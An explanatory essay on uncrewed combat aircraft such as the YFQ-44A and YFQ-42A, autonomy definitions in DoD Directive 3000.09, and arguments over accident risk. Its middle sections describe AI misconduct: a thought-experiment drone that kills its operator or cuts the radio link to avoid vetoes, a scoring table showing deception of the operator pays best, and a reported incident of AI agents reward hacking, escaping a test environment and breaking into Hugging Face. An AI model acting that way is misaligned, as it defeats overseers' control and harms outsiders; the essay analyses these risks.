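# Uncrewed combat aircraft and older weapons: which carries the greater risk of accident and escalation

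## What uncrewed combat aircraft are and how far they act alone

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a reusable military aircraft that can carry weapons and has no one aboard. Critics fear that once these aircraft pick their own targets, they will attack people and things their users never meant to attack, or widen a conflict that both sides wanted to keep small. Defenders, including Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril builds one of the aircraft, answer that weapons that cannot tell targets apart do worse, as do weapons used by tired or misinformed people.

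Both claims depend on which decisions the aircraft make and which ones people make for them.

### The aircraft

The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). These jets fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35 and take orders from people. The two builders are General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A Fury. (The Y marks a prototype; the production models are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.) The YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.

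Their main job, at least at first, is to shoot down other aircraft. They should also let crewed fighters see further, and they put more missiles in the air without putting more pilots at risk (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). Their weapon for now is the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that American fighters have carried for decades. The Fury carries it under the wings, while the Vengeance can also carry it in an internal bay, which keeps the aircraft's radar signature small (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

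The Air Force has not disclosed what it pays. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* carries an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or about $30 million each. But that estimate just multiplies the cost target that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, set when the programme began, so it isn't evidence that the makers have met the target. *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, from the Russian arms-trade centre ЦАМТО, also gives $30 million as a ceiling, roughly a third of the price of an F-35A. It describes the Fury as about six metres long, 2.3 tonnes at take-off and a little slower than sound, though these figures are second-hand.

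The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies on 17 June 2026. Its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, gives a goal of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Rogoway puts the near-term goal at 500 or more by 2032. In September General Atomics was still building aircraft at its own financial risk while the government finalised the funding, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*.

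Testing has moved quickly. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, the first live shot from an American CCA. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times, though, that the missile was inert and the target "digital", meaning that it existed only as data. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target", but he gave no details. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, under the control of software from the company Shield AI. Later that month the YFQ-42A fired its first missile. The Air Force hopes to begin operational service before 2030.

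Turkey and Australia fired missiles from similar aircraft at physical targets earlier. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma launched two missiles, one at a target drone. On 8 December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 at the Woomera range, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025).

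### What the word "autonomous" runs together

People who call a CCA autonomous may have any of three quite different things in mind.

One kind is flight autonomy, in which software handles takeoff, stability, navigation and landing. Airliner autopilots already do much of this, and hardly anyone in the dispute objects to it.

Mission autonomy is software that decides tactics, such as where to go, what to track and how to respond to a threat. The Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are now funded to develop it. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A common, government-owned technical standard lets engineers move any of the six companies' software from one type of aircraft to another. The airframe therefore does not determine how a CCA behaves in a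 fight. Two identical FQ-44 Furies could use different tactics, and an update could change the tactics of either one. A claim that the FQ-44 is safe is therefore incomplete without the software and version it applies to.

Authority to release a weapon is a permission, so it can change without any change to the aircraft. Engineers can build an aircraft whose computer is able to fire a missile, but commanders and governments decide whether it may. The Air Force says a person will always make that decision for CCAs, a promise examined in a separate section.

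A weapon can have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. The formation flights of November demonstrated mission autonomy, which is separate from the question of who may fire. A land mine can't fly or choose tactics, but once a soldier has armed it, it can explode without anyone's further permission. In public debate, people often assume that an aircraft that takes off by itself probably also fires by itself.

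### One interception, step by step

In Anduril's short account of the July test, which Trevithick quotes, the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. A real interception would need more than that. Suppose an unknown aircraft approaches a crewed fighter with a CCA beside it, and the Air Force keeps its current policy.

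1. Before take-off, people set the limits: the area, the rules for opening fire, and what the CCA may do without asking.

2. Flight software takes the CCA off and keeps it in position. Nobody steers it with a stick.

3. A radar picks up the stranger, and software turns the echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of position, speed and heading. The radar may be on the CCA, on the fighter or somewhere else entirely.

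4. Somebody has to establish what the track is. It could be an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner. Software can suggest a label, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. For wrongful engagements this is probably the step that matters most, and the July test could show next to nothing about it, because a target made of data leaves nothing to misidentify.

5. The operator orders the CCA to attack that track. The operator could be a fighter pilot: in October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed a General Atomics drone through a tablet in the cockpit, as described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*, and the Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first fighter to control CCAs, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. It could also be someone on the ground. In August 2026 the U.S.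 Air Force tried out portable command posts for the purpose.

6. Mission autonomy flies the CCA to a good firing position, and the aircraft launches the missile.

7. The AIM-120 flies towards the place where the target should be. Near the end it switches on its own small radar and homes in on what it finds there.

The official wording on step 6 is ambiguous. The U.S. Air Force's press release on the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the human decision is the order in step 5 and the computer works out the rest, perhaps including the exact moment of launch, but they are hard to reconcile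 if a person triggers the launch directly. The first reading seems more likely, and it implies that some time passes between the last human decision and the launch. The release does not give a limit for this delay.

### The directive's definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, distinguishes between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons that a person watches and can stop, so long as they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

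Under the directive, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An operator who designates four particular aircraft has therefore selected the targets. A general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft does not qualify, so an operator who designates "any fighter of that model" leaves the selection to the machine.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritise the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator selects the targets. Software could therefore do nearly all of the interception above, apart from steps 1 and 5, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. Most autonomous weapon systems need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems do not need this approval, and neither do some autonomous ones,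 mainly supervised defences against incoming attacks.

How well does the line hold up on actual weapons?

In its last seconds of flight, an AIM-120 homing missile searches with its own radar, which closely resembles selecting a target. The directive nevertheless counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the people who fire them follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. The classification therefore depends partly on what the shooter does. If another aircraft strays into view, the missile may well home in on it, but the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

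A land mine can kill or injure whoever sets it off, even years after it was laid. That seems more autonomous than anything in the CCA programme, although one can object that a mine does not "select" anything. The Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines and unguided bombs from the directive. The directive is a poor guide to the dispute between critics and defenders because it omits some of the least discriminating weapons being compared.

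The MQ-9 Reaper, the propeller-driven drone that the United States has used for strikes since the 2000s, also has no one aboard. But a crew on the ground controls it and chooses its targets, so the directive classes it as a "remotely operated platform", not an autonomous weapon system. The directive exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it does not cover a missile that the crew guides by holding a laser on the target.

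A CCA used as the Air Force describes is semi-autonomous, because a person picks the track and the aircraft attacks it. If the order were instead to "engage any hostile aircraft that enters this area", the same airframe with the same missile, and quite possibly the same software, would select its own targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon system.

### Where people dispute the line

As that example suggests, a sufficiently capable weapon could meet both definitions, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend it to do. The directive partly addresses this by sending systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to the senior review, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay from July 2026, argues that some weapons can already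 operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. Its example is the Altius, a small armed drone from Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who merely supervises, yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. The essay also notes that Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

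A delay between the order and the attack causes a different problem. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose a specific group, but it no longer exists in that form, and the directive does not say how tightly bound a group has to be. It is therefore unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Aircraft scatter faster than tanks, so the same question could arise within seconds for a CCA ordered to attack a flight of four, especially if two of the four turn away and another pair of aircraft crosses their path.

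The present policy is not fixed either. A White House memorandum has ordered a review of the directive. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the aircraft that the Air Force ordered in June will probably still be flying then.

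## What "going rogue" can mean

Critics of these aircraft often warn that one could "go rogue", a phrase people use for at least five different events with different causes and remedies. Asked in 2025 whether AI weapons might go rogue, Palmer Luckey told a television interviewer that he worried more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about "AI deciding that it's gonna wipe us all out", according to CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet*. His reply addresses only one meaning of the phrase, and probably the least likely event for a CCA. An aircraft could also shoot down an airliner simply because the airliner was mislabelled.

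### Five events under one name

The simplest meaning is a technical fault. A sensor fails or a programmer gets a value wrong, and the machine does something that nobody chose. This can happen even if the software doesn't learn, recognise anything or have a goal. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a US Navy test in which a "rogue drone" capsized a tugboat after three minutes out of human control, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. Hehir gives no cause, but a fault seems far more likely than a motive. A YFQ-42A has also crashed, which the section on software failures covers.

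A mistaken identification can happen even when every part works as the engineers built it. It requires software that assigns or suggests labels, and a person or another program that acts on them. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) gives an example that involves no autonomous weapon. Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza, rated how likely individual people were to be militants. The military approved it for identifying targets even though a check on a random sample had found an error rate of 10 per cent. The resulting list had more than 37,000 names, so if the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were wrong. The Patriot air-defence system, discussed in a later section, has misidentified aircraft in the same way.

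Software can also pursue a badly specified goal literally, doing what its score or instructions reward even though people left something out of them. This can happen only if the software chooses between courses of action by some measure of success, or if engineers trained it on one. Suppose a CCA's mission software earns credit for every second it keeps an intruder on its radar. When the intruder turns for home, the CCA follows it across the border because the score doesn't account for the border. The CCA has caused an international incident even though its radar worked and it identified the intruder correctly.

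To seize an uncrewed aircraft, an enemy only needs a way into its software to forge orders or replace part of the program. The aircraft may then carry out the enemy's orders flawlessly. Daniel Clarke of Cranfield University raised this problem at a London conference in May 2023, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. He said that people had already hacked self-driving cars, and he was willing to bet that all such vehicles, including military ones, still ran software descended from a robot race of 2004 and 2005. He asked why anyone would bomb a column of supply vehicles if they could turn the vehicles off.

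An opponent can cause an aircraft to make a mistaken identification without taking control of it from its users. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that camouflage, decoys or electronic warfare can distort what an AI system observes.

Most people, though, picture a system that pursues its own aims against its users. This would take far more capable software than anything described above. The software would need aims that persist when its instructions change, some representation of its users as an obstacle, and the ability to plan around them. It would probably also have to hide the plan until they could no longer stop it.

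From outside, a system with aims of its own can look just like one with a badly specified goal, since both competently do things their users don't want. If people correct the goal and the behaviour stops, the goal was the problem, whereas a system with its own aims would try to prevent the correction.

### Weapons that may have done as they were told

The two best-known killings by autonomous drones may not fit any of these descriptions, because the drones did what their users wanted. About two years ago, ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut, using software to pick their targets, and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area.

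The second case is harder to classify. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had programmed it to fly to the area, and its onboard AI then reportedly chose the target, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). The drone misidentified its target if the Russians meant it to find a military vehicle, but it worked as intended if they would have accepted any target in the city.

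Help Net Security considers the deliberate use of such weapons against civilians the gravest danger. Luckey, who sells the weapons, makes a similar point about evil people, but Help Net Security wants international red lines. Making a weapon follow orders more reliably does not reduce this danger.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described the most famous rogue drone at the London conference where Clarke spoke. The drone never flew, even in a simulator. Hamilton was not opposed to automation. He had worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 to save it from crashing, which pilots resisted because it took control from them, and he was involved in flight tests of robot F-16s that can dogfight.

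In Hamilton's account, as the Royal Aeronautical Society reported it, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. In training, the drone earned points for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator refused permission, which kept it from earning points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

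The story spread on social media, and in early June the Air Force denied it. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that people had probably taken Hamilton's remarks out of context (Losey and Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton corrected himself the day after the denial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. He told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said in the Society's update, because the outcome was plausible anyway.

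Stefanek's explanation doesn't fit well with Hamilton's original words, "we were training it in simulation". Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits better. The story is therefore no evidence that any drone has ever behaved like this. It may still be a good argument, depending on what it assumes.

### The arithmetic of disobedience

The logic is easier to see with numbers. Those below are purely illustrative.

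If a drone scores 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and its operator will veto strikes on three of the ten sites, it scores 70 points by obeying. By removing the operator first, it avoids the vetoes, destroys all ten sites and scores 100.

Now the trainers deduct 50 points for harming the operator. Removing the operator earns 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than obeying earns. But cutting the radio link also stops the vetoes, and because it harms nobody, it still earns 100. The trainers can penalise that too, but then they would have to penalise flying behind a mountain where the signal can't reach. They can only penalise the ways of missing an order that they think of.

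The 50-point penalty also has a weakness missing from Hamilton's story. The drone loses 10 points with each veto, so the penalty deters it from killing the operator only if the operator vetoes fewer than five sites. With six vetoes, the drone earns 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. The penalty therefore fails when the operator objects most, which is probably when something is badly wrong with the list of targets.

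Under a better rule, a site counts only if the operator has approved it. An operator who is dead or out of contact can't approve anything, so the drone does best by keeping the operator alive and connected. But it can still score above 70 by presenting three doubtful sites as certain.

| What the drone does | Every site counts | Every site counts, minus 50 for harming the operator | Only approved sites count |
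|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator at the start | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Cuts the radio link at the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misleads the operator into allowing all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the story, the operator approves or rejects each target, but the drone can fire without approval and still earn points for the kill. The story depends on this detail, which is easy to miss.

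### Would a CCA do it?

For Hamilton's story to happen, the software would also have to pursue the reward while in use, have a model of the operator, and be free to act on that model.

In reinforcement learning, a program normally receives points only during training. It tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and the training method makes the actions that score well more likely. Engineers then usually freeze the program, which keeps choosing the actions that scored well in training but no longer receives points. Homeland Security News Wire calls such systems static, as opposed to systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. Most AI systems are static, and it does not count either of the drone attacks in Ukraine as a case of military AI adapting to battlefield data.

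Freezing the program gives only partial protection, because a program that was rewarded in the simulator for killing its operator would still tend to do so after it was frozen. But it could only have learned this in a simulator that contained an operator it could kill, and engineers who simulate long-range air combat have little reason to include one. They would also have a chance to notice the behaviour before any aircraft flew.

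A program that plans during the mission, comparing possible courses of action and taking the one with the highest score, is closer to Hamilton's drone. It could choose a move that never came up in training. Little is public about how the CCA suppliers' software chooses its tactics, so this assumption may well hold in part.

It is more doubtful that a CCA would have a model of its operator. It has to track where its crewed fighter is, if only to protect it and avoid hitting it, and whether its radio link is working. That is much simpler than representing the pilot as the reason it scores 70 and not 100. Trial and error could produce the same behaviour without that representation, but again only in a simulator where the behaviour was possible and raised the score.

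The Air Force says that a person will order every attack by a CCA. If the aircraft's software enforces this, killing the operator would leave the CCA without the order it needs to attack. Its missile also limits its freedom to act, because the AIM-120 is made to hit aircraft and would be of little use against a command post or a radio tower.

But the operator may be sitting in an F-22, which an AIM-120 can hit. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told CBS News that the Fury would fly out in front with the crewed aircraft behind it. The pilot then relies on the correct identification of friendly aircraft and on the software lock on the missile, so whether the tactical software can bypass that lock matters a great deal.

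Under the present policy, a CCA looks very unlikely to attack its operator. Misleading the operator looks more plausible. If trainers reward the mission software for engagements that operators approve, and operators tend to approve tracks with confident labels, the software could learn to label doubtful tracks "hostile" with more confidence than the radar data justify. Nobody would have intended this, and it would look to the pilot like an ordinary mistaken identification.

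### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, did something rather similar on computer networks. Until then, it was fairly easy to dismiss this as speculation.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, in an effort to cheat on the test. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together on the cheating. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known time that a group of AI agents launched an attack without permission, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

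OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the four main causes OpenAI named: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others continued the work in their place.

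Reward hacking means getting the measured result by a method the designer did not intend. Hamilton's imaginary drone does this when it destroys the tower. OpenAI also found evidence that its own training may have encouraged reward hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned to recreate a program broke through to the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

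OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs. Around the end of May, a team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests (Financial Express' *Rise of rogue AI*), and Meta reported a similar problem.

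Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were pursuing a badly specified goal rather than aims of their own, since they were trying to pass the test that people had set them. But Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for the nonprofit METR, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Engadget considered it a failure of safeguards in a research setting and saw no sign that rogue agents were about to take over.

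Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. This fits badly with the milder reading, since an agent that only chased its own score would not do it. But the group was also trying to beat the test, so this may just be the same goal at a larger scale. The outside investigators had little chance to settle the question because OpenAI restricted them to one week of events and they relied on AI models to sift the records. According to The Indian Express, METR's chief scientist found the models' analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

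### From agents to aircraft

Gordon argues directly from OpenAI's agents to weapons. "Now imagine lethal *weapon-bearing* AI agents escaping," she writes, and she adds that it is already happening in Ukraine. Her example, the drone in Zaporizhzhia, doesn't show this, because nobody has reported that it escaped. It apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, so people had given up control of it before they launched it, and it didn't exceed its authority as OpenAI's agents did.

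A more modest argument still holds. Armies are willing to let software choose targets, and software trained to maximize a score sometimes does so in ways that nobody approved.

How far does that apply to a CCA? Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists four conditions that make unintended hacking by agents more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and harm to outsiders doesn't affect the score.

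Three of these could easily apply to aircraft software. A CCA that must protect a fighter from eight attackers with two missiles has a nearly impossible task. If engineers train tactics by counting simulated victories, the training rewards only the result. And if the simulator contains nothing but fighters, the software can't lose points for shooting at an airliner. All three come from choices about training and missions, so engineers and commanders can address them.

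The comparison is limited because a CCA has far fewer tools than a language-model agent. The agent can write and run new programs, so its choice of moves is almost unlimited. A CCA's mission software can steer, point sensors, exchange messages and, with permission, fire. The aircraft can also act only until its fuel runs out, whereas OpenAI's agents probed for gaps over many weeks. It is hard to see how such software could devise a scheme as elaborate as theirs.

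OpenAI had deliberately weakened its agents' safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how systems behave in normal use. It had also told the agents to attack computers, which makes the incident more relevant to weapons, because a combat aircraft is also meant to attack, and the fear is that it will attack the wrong targets.

A clear prohibition may not be enough either. METR found in 2025 that telling a model not to hack its reward had a negligible effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That result may not transfer from language models, which take instructions in words, to software that flies aircraft. But the trainers in Hamilton's story have a similar problem when they penalise one kind of cheating and get another.

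OpenAI's staff saw odd behaviour, judged that it did not matter and let the test go on. An air force could do the same with CCAs that fly slightly strange routes in exercises but keep winning, whatever software the aircraft run.

The gap in tools could also narrow if a supplier of mission autonomy software adds a language model that plans missions or advises the pilot on a track's identity.

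## What is compared with what

Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, so the failures described above count against an uncrewed combat aircraft only if the alternative would do less harm. People in this dispute have very different alternatives in mind. Luckey compares his company's weapons with a land mine, and almost any weapon looks good by that comparison. According to *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a report from the American research organisation CNA, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks such weapons should be perfect, because we expect human soldiers not to target civilians. No weapon could do better than a soldier who meets that expectation.

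A more useful rule, from *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016), is to compare autonomous weapons with existing weapons in realistic scenarios. Applying it takes some work, because we have to determine which existing weapon a CCA would replace and what to count.

### Luckey's argument

Luckey made his case in a television interview in May 2025. He said there was no moral high ground in making a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. "It's a question between smart weapons and dumb weapons," he said, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

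1. An army that gives up smart weapons will use dumb ones, because it won't go unarmed.
2. A weapon that can tell targets apart attacks fewer wrong ones.
3. The people who use it will want it to spare the wrong ones.
4. So refusing to build smart weapons has no moral advantage.

Luckey states only the first premise outright, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the others.

He also has money at stake. Anduril expected to have more than $6 billion in government contracts worldwide by the end of 2025. A seller will naturally pick the competitor that makes his product look best, so the example is worth examining closely, although his financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

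### The alternatives to a smart weapon

Countries sometimes give up a weapon without replacing it with a smarter version, though Luckey likes to answer calls for a ban on autonomous weapons by asking whether NATO should carry squirt guns or slingshots. The best-known case is mines. Most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

The treaty's history also partly supports Luckey. The United States and Russia never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they felt threatened. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, the kind a school bus would set off. So going without a weapon is a realistic option for some weapons and some countries, but probably least realistic for a country that expects an invasion.

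An army can also keep the weapons it has and use them more carefully. Lewis describes how the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did this under General Stanley McChrystal. Analysts reviewed several hundred incidents to learn which operations harmed civilians and why. Commanders changed their guidance, planners positioned snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and fewer bombs, and the force harmed fewer civilians over time. Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons leaves out this option. A fair test would compare a new weapon with the old one used by people trying to avoid mistakes.

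A CCA should be compared with crewed fighters and guided missiles, not with mines. If the Air Force had no CCAs, it would send another crewed fighter or rely on missiles fired from further back. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, DeVine's report for the US Congress, lists air-to-air combat among the missions in which uncrewed aircraft could replace crewed ones.

The crewed fighter would carry the same AIM-120 missile. Horowitz notes that pilots usually launch it from beyond visual range using long-range radar data, so a pilot in the forward aircraft would rarely have seen the target either. This weakens the common objection that CCAs remove a person who could look at the target before firing. Most of the difference must come from how well the software labels a track and how much attention the person who approves the shot can give it. Luckey told CBS News that he would like one person to command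 a hundred aircraft, which would leave that person less time to question each label than a pilot who commands one aircraft has.

Luckey was defending autonomous weapons in general, and his argument works better for some of the other kinds Anduril makes than for uncrewed combat aircraft. For example, an army might well choose between a minefield and a swarm of drones that can recognise a tank.

### Whether the software is reliable enough

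A weapon that tells targets apart badly could be worse than one whose users know it can't tell them apart at all, because they can keep the second weapon away from places with civilians. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how good the software is.

This became a public dispute in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't give the military unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic had ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Angelo (2026) writes in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that the label usually goes to firms from hostile countries. By 6 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would sue, though the two sides were still talking.

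"Frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," Amodei wrote, as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. But he also wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He therefore disagrees with Luckey less than the quarrel suggests. Both expect armies to want these weapons, and Amodei objects that current AI would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

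Angelo reports Luckey's reply that elected governments should decide how the military uses technology, and that anyone who wants companies to go beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy". He may be right about who should decide, but his reply doesn't address reliability, because a government with every right to use a weapon may still be using an unreliable one.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, and the models run only in data centres, not on the weapons. According to Transformer, Anthropic doesn't think the location matters much, because drones can stay connected to a data centre. A model there could carry out most of the steps leading up to an attack. The same would be true of a CCA that took advice from a language model on the ground.

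It is unclear how much of this applies to CCAs as they are now, because Amodei was talking about general-purpose models such as Claude. A CCA's mission software comes from other companies and has a narrower job, so it could be more reliable at that job, or less. Transformer compares autonomous weapons with Waymo's self-driving taxis, which mostly work, but only after the company collected data from millions of miles of driving, and only in places it has mapped carefully. Makers of autonomous weapons have nothing comparable. The article also says that the AI-guided Bumblebee drones in Ukraine are less accurate than skilled humans. This weakens Luckey's comparison with mines, since a skilled human is a more likely alternative to an autonomous weapon than a mine is.

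On the other side, Lewis argues that the answer depends on the setting. Software can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, because they move so differently, but it would have much more trouble telling an insurgent without a uniform from a local man with a gun for self-defence. He concludes that militaries should certify a weapon only for settings in which it can make the distinction. By that reasoning, a CCA running the same software might be good enough over an empty ocean in wartime but not near a busy air route.

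Lewis goes further than Luckey in one respect. He writes that if a country could show that an autonomous weapon lowers the risk to civilians in a certain setting, the law of war might oblige the country to use it there. But the country would need data to show this, and no public error rate exists for a CCA.

### CNA's finding of low risk

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also cite Lewis's main conclusion, that the real risk from the most common concerns "is low" when measured by harms such as civilian and friendly-fire deaths. The concerns he examined, which journalists and diplomats raise most often, are that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. He compares the public debate to BP making its employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before its Deepwater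 Horizon rig exploded.

His result rests on two arguments, not on a count of casualties. One is that military AI is narrow, meaning that each program does a specific task, while the most frightening scenarios require a general AI that can reason about anything. The other is that soldiers use weapons within a system of orders, rules and legal reviews, which would catch many errors.

Lewis's argument from narrow AI applies less well now than it did in 2018, when he wrote that general AI existed only in science fiction. People still disagree about whether any system counts as general AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face don't look much like tools built for a single task. His argument still applies fairly well to the software that flies a CCA.

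More importantly, a narrow system can do plenty of damage. Of the five events that people call "going rogue", only one, a machine pursuing its own aims, needs anything like a general AI. Lewis knew this, and in his next chapter he warns of "serious and immediate risks", including attacks on civilians and on friendly forces. He worries that an aircraft out of radio contact won't get the corrections that usually stop a misunderstanding from becoming an accident, and that operators will trust a system more than it deserves. So his report supports the claim that the public worries about the wrong things, but not the claim that autonomous weapons are safe.

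### What people use the weapon for

Suppose the software works well. Whether it spares civilians still depends on what its users tell it to attack.

Horowitz gives the optimistic case that militaries probably won't field unpredictable weapons, because such weapons are less likely to accomplish the mission. Machines also don't get tired and presumably don't feel rage, whereas fatigue and rage lead human soldiers to kill people unnecessarily. This is persuasive for errors that hurt the user, such as shooting down a friendly fighter or wasting a missile on a decoy. It is less persuasive for errors that hurt other people, because a commander who doesn't care who is in the target area has little reason to demand a weapon that makes fewer of them.

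The American "signature strikes" in Pakistan were a less extreme case. Drone crews attacked people without knowing who they were, because their behaviour matched that of militants. Lewis says the strikes killed noncombatants, including several hostages. The problem was the rule for choosing targets, because the weapons hit what the crews aimed at. Lewis fears machine learning could make such rules even harder to examine.

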